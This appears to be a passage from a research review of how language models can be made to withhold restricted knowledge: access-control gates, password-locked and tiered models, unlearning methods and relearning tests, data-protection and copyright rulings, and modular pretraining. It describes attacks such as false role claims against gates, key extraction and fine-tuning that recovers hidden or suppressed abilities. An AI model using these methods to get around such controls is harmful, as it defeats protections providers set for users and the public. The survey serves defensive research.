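Locket can only answer or refuse. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAC, a gate designed to give different departments different answers to the same question. It needs no fine-tuning and relies on the observation that a model's middle layers produce recognisably different activations for the same question when the permissions attached to it differ.

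Before deployment, the operator runs labelled examples through the model and averages the activations for each department. The average, called an anchor, marks the region where that department's permitted questions tend to fall. When a user asks something, the software measures how far the activations lie from the anchor of the user's own department. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the service refuses. In between, the software adjusts the activation h in each selected layer:

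h_new = h + α(c_own − h) − β Σ (c_other − h)

c_own is the user's anchor, and the sum runs over the anchors of departments whose information the user is not allowed to see. The first term pulls the activation towards permitted material, and the second pushes it away from restricted material. Zhang and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and β = 0.02 because stronger pulls made the text less fluent.

In a test on 11,000 synthetic questions about a company with five departments, the gate's violation rate was 0.5% to 0.9% across three models, compared with 1.8% to 3.3% when the access rules were in the system prompt. This rate counts restricted terms in the output, so it could miss a leak that uses different words. The difference was larger when users falsely claimed another role. Those attempts succeeded 8% to 10% of the time against the gate and 28% to 31% against the written rules. Answers took 10%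 to 25% longer than without access rules.

Liu and colleagues said an external filter could not provide partial answers, and AAAC offers some evidence that a gate can. The gain was not uniform, though. On Gemma-7B, one of the three models, AAAC's answers met the user's legitimate request less often than answers under written rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurately labelled examples, handles overlapping permissions poorly and treats each question separately, so a user might collect restricted information over several turns. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a related approach that limits how much of the model's computation each user's request may use, without changing the weights.

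### Scrambling the last step

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, puts the gate just before the model converts its final activations into word probabilities. The software can reorder the numbers in each activation, flip some of their signs and reflect the result. These operations are reversible, so with the correct key the software undoes them and the model writes normally. Otherwise the activations stay scrambled and the word probabilities are meaningless. A fresh random value changes the scrambling for each request, so that an attacker can't work it out once and reuse the answer.

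Khan made separate keys for general, coding and mathematical use. The right key produced a suitable response in at least 91% of trials, and a wrong key did so in at most 10%. The gate slowed text generation by about 40%, which Khan attributes partly to unoptimised code. Each benchmark had only about 20 items. On one, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 66.7% with the key, compared with 94.4% in its original form.

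K-OTG locks a role or the whole model, so by itself it cannot keep one topic from a user who is allowed to see the rest. Khan also assumes that nobody can remove the scrambling code and that the server's secret stays safe. In ordinary service the scrambling does little, because the system answers an unauthorised request with a fixed block message before the model generates any text, as a normal login check could.

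### What is left when someone can fine-tune the model

Anyone who holds the weights can skip Locket's adapters as easily as they can skip the gates in AAAC and K-OTG. SudoLM's lock is part of the weights, so nobody can skip it, but further training may remove it.

The best evidence comes from password-locked models. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built them in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* to test whether developers could discover an ability that a model was hiding. They trained models to imitate a stronger model's answers when the password was right, and a weaker model's answers when it was missing or wrong. Fine-tuning on a small number of demonstrations was enough to recover the hidden ability, according to El Feghali and colleagues, who argue that SudoLM shares this weakness. An attacker doesn't need the key if a few examples can teach the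 model to behave as though it were always present. Liu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, so it is unknown how quickly their lock would fail, but its design offers no obvious protection.

El Feghali and colleagues respond with Tiered Language Models, which are meant for open release, where anyone can download and retrain the model. The key is a list of swaps that exchanges attention heads and single MLP neurons between layers. It moves about 5% of the parameters without changing their values. Anyone can run the model as downloaded, but a user with the key can apply the swaps first to get a different model.

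A finished model can't survive such a rearrangement. When the researchers made random swaps affecting 5% of the parameters of Qwen-3-8B, its MMLU score dropped from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore pretrain both arrangements together on public text. Only the rearranged model adjusts the movable 5%, so the public model learns to depend on the other 95%. In a second stage, they freeze that 95% and train the movable part on the private material, using the rearranged model. The loss is

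L = L_private + β · KL(P_before ‖ P_now)

where L_private measures errors on the private material and the KL term measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have moved from their earlier values.

The researchers used this method to store 400 invented biographies in a 180-million-parameter model. The model recalled every fact when rearranged and none in its public arrangement. A 650-million-parameter model learned Spanish and instruction-following in the same way, again without its public arrangement gaining the ability. The method can add as little as 5% to pretraining computation, although the 180-million-parameter model also needed about 6% more steps to match a conventional model on public text.

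The researchers then fine-tuned the public model on half of the biographies to see whether it would recall the other half. After 100 passes through the data it recalled none of that other half, just like a model that had never seen any. This small relearning test gave a more encouraging result than tests of password-locked models, but the experiment didn't include a password-locked model for comparison. Invented biographies are also an easy case for the defender, because knowing one person's salary doesn't help anyone work out another's. In virology or programming the facts are related, so an attacker with half of the material might work out some of the rest, or teach the model the subject again.

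El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge the other gaps. Their models are very small by current standards, the paper offers no proof of security, and the private training leaves traces in the weights. A simple detector could partly identify which parameters the key moves, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 54%, but not where it moves them. A determined attacker could combine this with other analysis to narrow the search for the key.

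### When a key leaks

Stealing a key is often easier than attacking the model. SudoLM has one fixed key for all authorised users, which Liu and colleagues list among its limitations, along with its having only two levels of access. If one doctor passes the key on, everyone who receives it gets all the privileged knowledge, and the provider can't tell from the key who leaked it. Replacing the key requires retraining the model. The provider could reduce the danger by keeping the key on its own server and inserting it only after a doctor logs in. Users would then have no key to copy, though He and colleagues warn that attackers may still extract a password from the model.

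Locket avoids that risk because it has no password to extract. Customers can still share their logins, but the provider can suspend an account without changing the model. AAAC also relies on the provider's login system, and Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody steals a credential. Khan recommends that a trusted service handle K-OTG's keys for the same reason.

A leaked key would do the most damage to a Tiered Language Model. Part of the key is nearly useless, since recall of the biographies stayed close to zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the key. But the complete key for the 650-million-parameter model is only about 13 kilobytes, so it is easy to pass on. El Feghali and colleagues also trained a version with three keys for successive levels of access, which would limit the harm if only the lowest-level key leaked. However, once people have downloaded the weights, the developer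 can't change the key that unlocks their copies, so anyone who later obtains it can use it indefinitely.

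## The case for deleting the knowledge, and whether deletion succeeds

Deletion requires no key that could leak. If a fact is truly absent from the weights, no prompt can elicit it, retraining on other facts can't restore it, and someone who steals the weights doesn't get it. A topic lock has to withstand every question asked while the model is in service, and no provider can test them all in advance.

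Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, the unlearning method published with the WMDP benchmark. RMU withstood many automated attacks, but other researchers then got past it with prompts written by hand. A good score against known attacks can therefore overstate how safe a model is. If a provider could show that the information was absent from the model, it would not have to predict the next attack. Someone could still paste the missing material into a prompt, but only if they already had it.

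The argument only works if "absent" has a strict meaning, and Deeb and Roger supply one. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that the true year had been 1949 and that the training data had said so. If unlearning has removed the fact, the finished weights give no clue to which of these two worlds the model came from. With Y for the correct answer, θ for the weights after the original training and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

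I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Exact unlearning asks whether the developer has undone the effect of certain documents. This condition asks whether a particular fact is still in the weights, whichever document it came from. An intercept plainly fails it. Unlearning is supposed to meet it, and whether it does is a matter for experiment.

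### Training a model to write like a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) describe Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), one of the more carefully designed unlearning methods, in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*. They object that earlier methods didn't clearly specify what the model should write once the knowledge was gone. RMU, for instance, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text, so the model may produce gibberish. ELM's explicit target is a model that writes about the topic as a novice would.

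The model itself supplies the standard. A language model can estimate how probable a text is after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert in the topic, and again after one that presents a novice. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities shows which kind of writer the model takes to be the more likely author. Gandikota and colleagues use this judgement to adjust the probability of each possible next word w:

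P_target(w) ∝ P(w) · [P(w | novice) / P(w | expert)]^η

Here η sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the next word is either a technical term or an everyday one. The model gives the technical term a probability of 60% without any introduction, 80% after the expert introduction and 20% after the novice one. With η = 1, the technical term's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15, and the everyday word's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives the technical term a probability of about 9%.

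Training then makes the model reproduce the adjusted probabilities without any introduction. The loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ L_erase + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_fluency

L_erase measures how far the model's predictions are from the target on texts about the unwanted topic. For biosecurity, Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 excerpts of up to 700 characters each. L_retain keeps predictions on other texts close to the original model's. L_fluency trains the model on passages generated from the adjusted probabilities, because smaller models otherwise wrote nonsense about the erased topic. The training changes only adapters in the early layers, where Geva and colleagues found that models gather facts about a subject. Locket also uses adapters.

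The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. Guessing gives about 25%.

| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 |
| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 |
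| | ELM | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 |

ELM barely beat RMU on Zephyr-7B, the model on which researchers had developed RMU, but beat it by much more on Llama. Its text about erased topics was also more fluent than RMU's on Zephyr, though not on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ELM's erasure relies mostly on the comparison between expert and novice. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target based on that comparison with random values, Zephyr's biology score fell only to 57.9%. When they dropped L_retain, its MMLU score fell to 23.6%. In a separate test on Harry Potter, ELM lowered Llama-2-7B's score on multiple-choice questions from 66.4% to 38.3%. Eldan and Russinovich's model, which had seemed to forget the books almost completely, still scored 58.6%.

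Gandikota and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that the knowledge is gone. First, an automated search for text that would provoke a hazardous answer found none in 5,000 steps, and in one trial the model described a Japanese band. Second, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a layer's activations. The probes did little better than chance at every layer.

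Failed probes are weaker evidence of deletion than they seem. Deeb and Roger point out that probes fail on RMU models too, even though people have extracted hazardous knowledge from those models with prompts. A probe reads only the model's activations, and a fact can stay in the weights without appearing there. ELM's design also gives some reason for doubt, because the original weights stay unchanged beneath the adapter. As with Locket, anyone who held the weights could leave the adapter out, unless the developer had merged it into the original weights before releasing the model. Gandikota and colleagues warn that a model may retain knowledge their measures miss, and that this could create a false sense of security. Their main experiments did not include retraining.

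### A test that tells hidden facts from missing ones

The relearning test involves retraining the model. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions about the dates of 100 unrelated twentieth-century events. A developer makes the model unlearn all 100 dates, and the score drops to 30. A tester then retrains the model on the correct dates of 80 events and asks about the other 20.

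Learning that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help anyone work out when Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. If unlearning had deleted the dates, the retrained model could only guess, and it would get about 5 of the 20 questions right. If it gets 16 right, the same as before unlearning, the answers must have been in the weights all along, because the retraining could not have taught them. Unlearning had trained the model to suppress the answers, and the retraining reversed that.

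Earlier researchers had measured how quickly a model relearned the removed facts themselves. Deeb and Roger see two problems with that. Nobody knows how many steps of training separate a hidden fact from a missing one, and a method designed to slow down fine-tuning could score well without removing anything. Their version avoids both by testing only facts that the retraining did not include. They summarise the result as

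recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

with both accuracies measured on the held-out facts.

This recovery rate never falls to zero on multiple-choice questions, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. For the same reason, it slightly overstates partial recovery. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is 79% of the original margin over guessing.

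### What Deeb and Roger recovered

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts the model had learned in its original training. One set covered the years of major twentieth-century events. A second came from MMLU, with the subjects grouped so that one group would reveal little about another. The third was a version of WMDP without questions that relied on the same information. In each run, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others.

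They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference raises the model's error on the forget set while holding it down on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + α L_retain

The second method was RMU. The third fine-tuned the model on false statements, one for each wrong option in a question. Unlearning should remove a fact in every format, so Deeb and Roger unlearned from plain text, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

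Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered scores on the forget set, while training on false statements lowered them less. After retraining, recovery rates were at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets. Deeb and Roger concluded that most of the information was hidden, and that the techniques then in use were closer to training a model to refuse than to removing what it knew.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they also had to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. They applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25% and the model became useless, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

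The results differed for a fourth set of facts, invented names with random years of birth, which Deeb and Roger taught the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU again left most of the information in place, but after gradient difference or false statements the recovery rate was below 35%, close to what guessing would produce. This difference appeared only after a reviewer spotted that an early version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, which makes facts added this way easier to remove. They had only one such dataset, so the explanation is tentative. The result is still a problem for TOFU, whose invented authors are also taught by fine-tuning, because a method that deletes them may fail on facts from the original training.

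Deeb and Roger checked whether retraining could itself teach a model the held-out birthdays. When they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, it reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones, so learning some birthdays helped very little with the others. They also built a model in which the knowledge was certainly hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

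A subtler objection is that deletion may leave a recognisable gap, which a little retraining lets the model fill from the surrounding weights. But if those weights determine a fact that nobody could guess, such as an exact year, they still contain it, and the mutual information between the weights and the fact is not zero.

A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one. Deeb and Roger note that a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The test also needs facts that don't follow from one another, so it doesn't suit a skill such as programming. And it may be stricter than safety requires, since knowledge that is very hard to reach could be safe enough. Deeb and Roger prefer the stricter standard because it is so difficult to measure how hard knowledge is to reach.

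### Newer methods and the same test

Research since then has concentrated on making unlearning survive retraining. Much of it starts from negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model to find the unwanted answers less probable than a frozen copy does. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains why NPO is fragile. It leaves the weights in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small push in the wrong direction brings the knowledge back. The remedy it describes is to train against the worst small push δ that an attacker could give the weights θ:

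min over θ, max over δ, of L(θ + δ)

A model trained to withhold the material even under the worst perturbation of a given size should also withhold it after light retraining. This training makes the model more stable, but that stability is not evidence that the information is gone.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports tests of a defence called BECON, added to NPO, on WMDP biology questions with Zephyr-7B. The paper scores effectiveness as one minus accuracy, so guessing would give 0.75. NPO alone started at 0.74 and fell to 0.37 after retraining on 60 examples. That corresponds to 63% accuracy, almost exactly what Gandikota and colleagues measured for the original model, so the retraining undid the unlearning. With BECON, effectiveness after the same retraining was 0.64, or 36% accuracy. This is a real improvement, but Deeb and Roger retrained on ten times as many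 questions, and BECON may not hold against that many.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a different explanation. Existing methods mainly alter the dominant components of a model's internal representations, those along which the representations vary most, and retraining easily restores these. Minor Component Unlearning alters the minor components instead, and its developers report significantly less recovery on WMDP and on twentieth-century dates. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total change to the weights is a poor guide to robustness, because a large change may fall on weights that matter mainly for permitted knowledge rather than on those the unwanted knowledge depends on.

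Some of this work now aims to delay relearning. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), for example, judges an unlearned model partly by the length of that delay. A long delay helps against an attacker with little money or patience, but Deeb and Roger warned against this kind of measure because a model can be slow to retrain and still hold all the knowledge. They had already tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After a wider search over training settings, they reached the same accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

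A failed attempt at recovery is also weak evidence of deletion. The experiments in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* removed single directions from the activations of several unlearned models. This raised scores on the forgotten material for some unlearning methods but produced no confirmed recovery for gradient difference. Deeb and Roger, however, had already recovered knowledge from gradient-difference models by retraining them. None of these newer results establishes that a method removes facts learned in the original training. The best of them show that relearning has become slower or less complete.

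### Suppression that scores as erasure

Some researchers try to settle the matter by looking inside the model instead of retraining it. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, first find a direction d in the activations that is characteristic of a person or other subject. They then add a gate that changes the activation h to

h_new = h + α⟨h, d⟩d

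where ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far h points along d. At α = −1, the starting value, the gate removes that part of the activation and leaves everything else alone. This is suppression, as Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore use the gated model's refusals as training examples for an adapter, and once the adapter has learned to refuse, they take the gate away.

To check whether the result is more than a refusal, the researchers measure how often the model mentions the subject's name and combine this with a second measurement, EL10. EL10 reflects how much probability the model puts on the name in the first steps of its answer, even if the name never appears. If the model rarely mentions the name and EL10 is below 1, they count the result as "true erasure". If the name is absent from the answers but EL10 is above 1, they call it obfuscation.

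Of nine models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, four met the standard for true erasure and three showed only obfuscation. The other two, both small reasoning models, still named the subject too often to count as either. DeepSeek 8B never named the subject, so it would have passed if judged only by its answers, but its EL10 was 6.19.

The label "true erasure" is too strong, however. The training penalizes the probability of the subject's name, which is also what EL10 measures. A low EL10 therefore shows that the penalty worked, but not what would happen if someone retrained the model on facts about other erased people. Mahmood and colleagues also say that standard models achieve true erasure whatever their size, but in their own results the standard Llama 3B is among the obfuscators. On TOFU, the method came very close to a model retrained without the forget set (0.99 against 1.00 for forgetting),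 though TOFU tests facts learned in fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove.

### Facts that follow from other facts

The relearning test deliberately uses unrelated facts, but most facts are connected to others. A model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still contain the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly, and it can then infer that they are siblings without any retraining.

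*Making LLMs Truly Forget* describes a method for finding and breaking such routes. The method queries the model about everything connected with the target fact and also decodes names from the model's middle layers that don't appear in its answers. A second model then checks which chains of facts imply the target. Since removing any one link breaks a chain, the method looks for the set of facts that breaks all the chains with the least total loss. It uses the model's confidence in a fact as the measure of the loss from deleting it.

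Suppose we want a model to forget that Ron is Ginny's brother, which it could deduce from either their father or their mother. It is 90% confident that Arthur is Ron's father, 70% that he is Ginny's, 80% that Molly is Ron's mother and 60% that she is Ginny's. Deleting all four facts removes a total confidence of 3.0. Deleting only the less certain fact about each parent removes 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 and still prevents both deductions, but the model also forgets who Ginny's parents are.

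The experiments used two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Each model was tested on 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, chosen because many chains led to them. The score for unlearning is 0 if the model's confidence in the chains is unchanged and 1 if every chain is broken. A second score measures how often the model still gives its original answers about nearby facts. The table shows results for NPO, one of five unlearning methods tested.

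| Facts removed with NPO | Qwen: chains broken | Qwen: nearby facts kept | Gemma: chains broken | Gemma: nearby facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Removing only the targets damaged the chains more than one might expect, probably because unlearning also affects related facts, but many chains remained usable, especially in Gemma. Removing all the supporting facts broke every chain in Gemma, but the model no longer answered any related questions as it had before. The minimum cut was a reasonable compromise on both models.

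Two further results are discouraging for anyone who wants to delete a whole topic. The average score for broken chains on Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. When the experimenters trained adapters instead of changing all the weights, removing only the targets achieved almost nothing. For three of the five methods the score was negative, meaning the model had become more confident in the supporting facts. ELM also relies on adapters, but it aims at a whole field rather than single facts, so the adapter result may not apply to ELM.

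These scores measure whether the model still knows the supporting facts, and the main experiments did not retrain the models. If a fact's chains were broken and retraining did not recover it, there would be good reason to consider it deleted. No experiment described here has applied both checks.

### Whether the law requires deletion

The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it also matters in law. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, people can require an organisation to erase their personal data in certain cases. Examples are when the organisation processed the data unlawfully, or when the person withdraws consent and the organisation has no other legal ground for keeping the data. There are exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Article 17 was written with records in mind and doesn't specify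 whether a model's weights contain personal data. If they do, a filter that hides the data from users does not erase it.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and asked regulators to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from it is insignificant, and so is the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

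A good filter reduces the risk from queries but not from direct extraction, so a provider that only filters answers must also rely on keeping the weights secure. The Board allows regulators to consider who has access, and it mentions output filters among the measures that can reduce the risk to individuals. A filter can therefore strengthen a provider's case, but it cannot establish that the provider has erased anything. The Board also accepts that a regulator may in some cases order a company to delete a model developed with unlawfully processed data.

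Copyright law raises the similar question of whether weights that can reproduce a work are a copy of it. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I decided that they are, in a case the German collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI over nine German songs. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had stored the lyrics. OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the court held that fixing a work in mathematical form, even as probability values, counts as reproduction. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics are stored, because simple requests for a song's words produced them in recognisable form.

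The court found two separate infringements, one in the lyrics the model had memorised and one in its answers, according to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*. It also rejected OpenAI's defence under the European text and data mining exception, which it read as covering temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model. On this reasoning, a provider that filters lyrics out of the answers addresses only the second infringement, because the model still contains the lyrics. The judgment is not final. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was appealing, arguing that the court had misunderstood how models work.

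The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a service that generates music. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it compared the model to a JPEG image or an MP3 recording, which are copies even though compression discards some detail. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* adds that a stored work can be an unlawful copy even if users don't see it, provided that a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve all of it. Providers that use filtering may therefore be able to argue that a work no prompt can retrieve doesn't meet this condition. That argument is untested, and relearning experiments could weaken it. If suppressed lyrics came back after retraining on other songs, a claimant could say that the weights had held them all along. Suno has announced an appeal.

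On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, the English High Court took a different view in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, claimed that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy of its photographs. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* reports that the judge held that an infringing copy must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion never had. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that any of it took place in the United Kingdom.

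According to BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*, Getty also dropped its claim about the images that the model produced after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. Simply blocking prompts was enough to end that part of the dispute, and the judgment meant that Stability AI did not have to change the weights. Providers of language models should be careful about relying on the judgment, because it depended on the finding that Stable Diffusion stored no copies. A court applying the same rule might reach a different finding about a model that can recite a song from memory.

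The English position could also change. The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025 (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*), and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

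## The case for keeping restricted knowledge in removable parts of the model

Deletion is difficult because ordinary training spreads a fact across weights that the model also uses for other things. A developer who has not yet trained the model can avoid this problem. The simplest way is to filter text on the restricted topic out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

The drawback is that each class of user needs its own filtered model, and training several is too expensive at the largest sizes. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting the same result from one training run by controlling which weights learn from which text. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gathers knowledge of each restricted subject into a *module*, a set of weights that the provider can switch off or remove. On this view,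 developers must choose between hiding and deleting knowledge only because of how they usually train models. Tiered Language Models also separate the knowledge during training, but use a secret rearrangement of weights instead of a switch.

The software company AE Studio developed GRAM with researchers at Anthropic and published it in July 2026.

### How GRAM fills a module

Training starts from random weights, with extra neurons added to the MLP in every layer. These neurons form small groups, one for each restricted subject, and the groups for one subject across all the layers make up its module. The output of a layer's MLP is then

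h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i · E_i(h_in)

where E_core is the ordinary MLP, E_i is the part of module i in that layer, and m_i is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

The developer labels the training text by subject, and the label determines which weights the text updates. On a batch of virology papers, the general weights and the virology module predict the next words together. Training always updates the module to reduce the prediction errors, but it updates the general weights, which include the attention weights and word embeddings, only with a probability the developer chooses. Specialised virology knowledge therefore tends to build up in the module.

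The general weights always learn from general text. Sometimes a randomly chosen module also runs and learns from it, which prepares the general weights to work with or without that module. Once the model is deployed, the provider sets m_i to 0 for each subject the user isn't allowed to access. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies when it describes the general weights as frozen while the model learns from restricted text. In the experiments, training also updated those weights on about 30% of the restricted batches in a small model and on half of them in a larger one, so some restricted knowledge could reach weights that the provider never switches off.

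### The compute ratio

To measure what a switch removes, Roland and colleagues start from the model's loss, which is higher the worse it predicts the next word. They compare it with the loss of a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the text:

compute ratio = baseline training steps needed to reach this model's loss / baseline training steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. A GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 10,000 steps, so its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. With the module on, the ratio should be close to 1.

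Loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so a ratio of 0.5 can correspond to a small difference in loss and doesn't mean that half of the knowledge is gone. If loss were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, for example, a model stopped halfway through training would have a loss only 7% higher than at the end. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper should have a ratio above zero, because it learns English and some biology from general text. The fair comparison is therefore with a filtered model.

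The developers let the general weights learn from restricted text because this improves the model's performance on permitted subjects, although it also weakens the switch. In Roland and colleagues' smallest model, when the general weights never learned from restricted text, the average ratio was 0.88 for subjects switched on and 0.69 for subjects switched off. When they always did, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89.

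### Switching off a story topic

That smallest model had 26 million parameters and learned from two million computer-generated children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four topics had modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five filtered models, one on only the other 44 topics and four on those 44 plus one restricted topic each.

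The single GRAM model came close to all five. For alien encounters, both GRAM and the filtered model scored 0.99 with the topic included and 0.69 without it. In one test story, a boy hears a whirring noise outside his home. The model continued with a small glowing alien in the yard when the module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Removing the topic of bygone eras barely reduced the model's ability to write about them. The score after removal was 0.90 with both GRAM and filtering, presumably because the remaining stories teach a model almost everything it needs to write about the past. Methods that sort text by topic cannot remove knowledge that the permitted text also teaches.

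### Four restricted domains

The next model had 800 million parameters and trained on more realistic data. This consisted of about 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens in each of four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The programming language Lisp stood in for specialist code.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was data filtering, which used five separate models. The second used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common kind of adapter, with one adapter for each restricted domain added to a frozen model trained only on general text. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a model as uncertain as possible about the next word in restricted text.

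They then simulated an attack by fine-tuning each model on 512 passages from a removed domain, about half a million tokens, and measuring its loss on other text from that domain. The table gives average compute ratios over five configurations, one with every restricted domain removed and four that each kept one of those domains. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower in the last two.

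| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Before the attack, MaxEnt seemed to have removed the most knowledge. Afterwards it was almost back to the level of a model trained on everything, so it had mostly suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it. Deeb and Roger found the same for other unlearning methods. The attack raised GRAM only from 0.54 to 0.63.

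In this attack, unlike in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, training on one virology paper does help a model predict another. The filtered models had never seen the removed domains and still rose by 0.05, so that much of the improvement is new learning. GRAM rose by 0.09, and the extra may be restricted knowledge that had leaked into the general weights. MaxEnt was the only unlearning method in the comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how a more recent one would have done.

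GRAM's lead over filtering on the domains it kept also warrants some caution. Its training sampled restricted text at three to four times that text's share of the data, and Roland and colleagues think it also benefited from learning all four domains together.

The results varied widely between domains. With only the virology module on, Roland and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.07 for specialist code, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Removing Lisp was easy because the general text contained none. Cybersecurity probably overlaps with ordinary material about computers, and LoRA did little better there, at 0.72. A provider mainly worried about cybersecurity would have gained far less from this switch than the average of 0.54 suggests.

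### Whether GRAM is better than adapters

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in the main test and is a more familiar technique. LoRA's general weights never learn from labelled restricted text, which may explain its slightly lower scores on removed domains. Both methods need about as much training computation as one ordinary run, while filtering needs as much as five.

GRAM did better than LoRA when a user was entitled to several domains at once. Its virology score fell from 0.99 with only the virology module on to 0.95 with all four modules on, while LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78 when all four adapters ran together. He and colleagues had a similar problem when they combined the adapters in Locket. GRAM's score on general text also fell, from 0.96 to 0.90. But it had never trained with more than one module on, and Roland and colleagues don't yet know why its modules combine so well.

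A module can also run at partial strength. When the researchers gradually raised the virology module's weight from 0 to 1, the virology score rose and the score on general text stayed flat. A provider could in principle offer an intermediate level of access, although nobody has worked out which questions a model could answer with the module at half strength.

### Larger models

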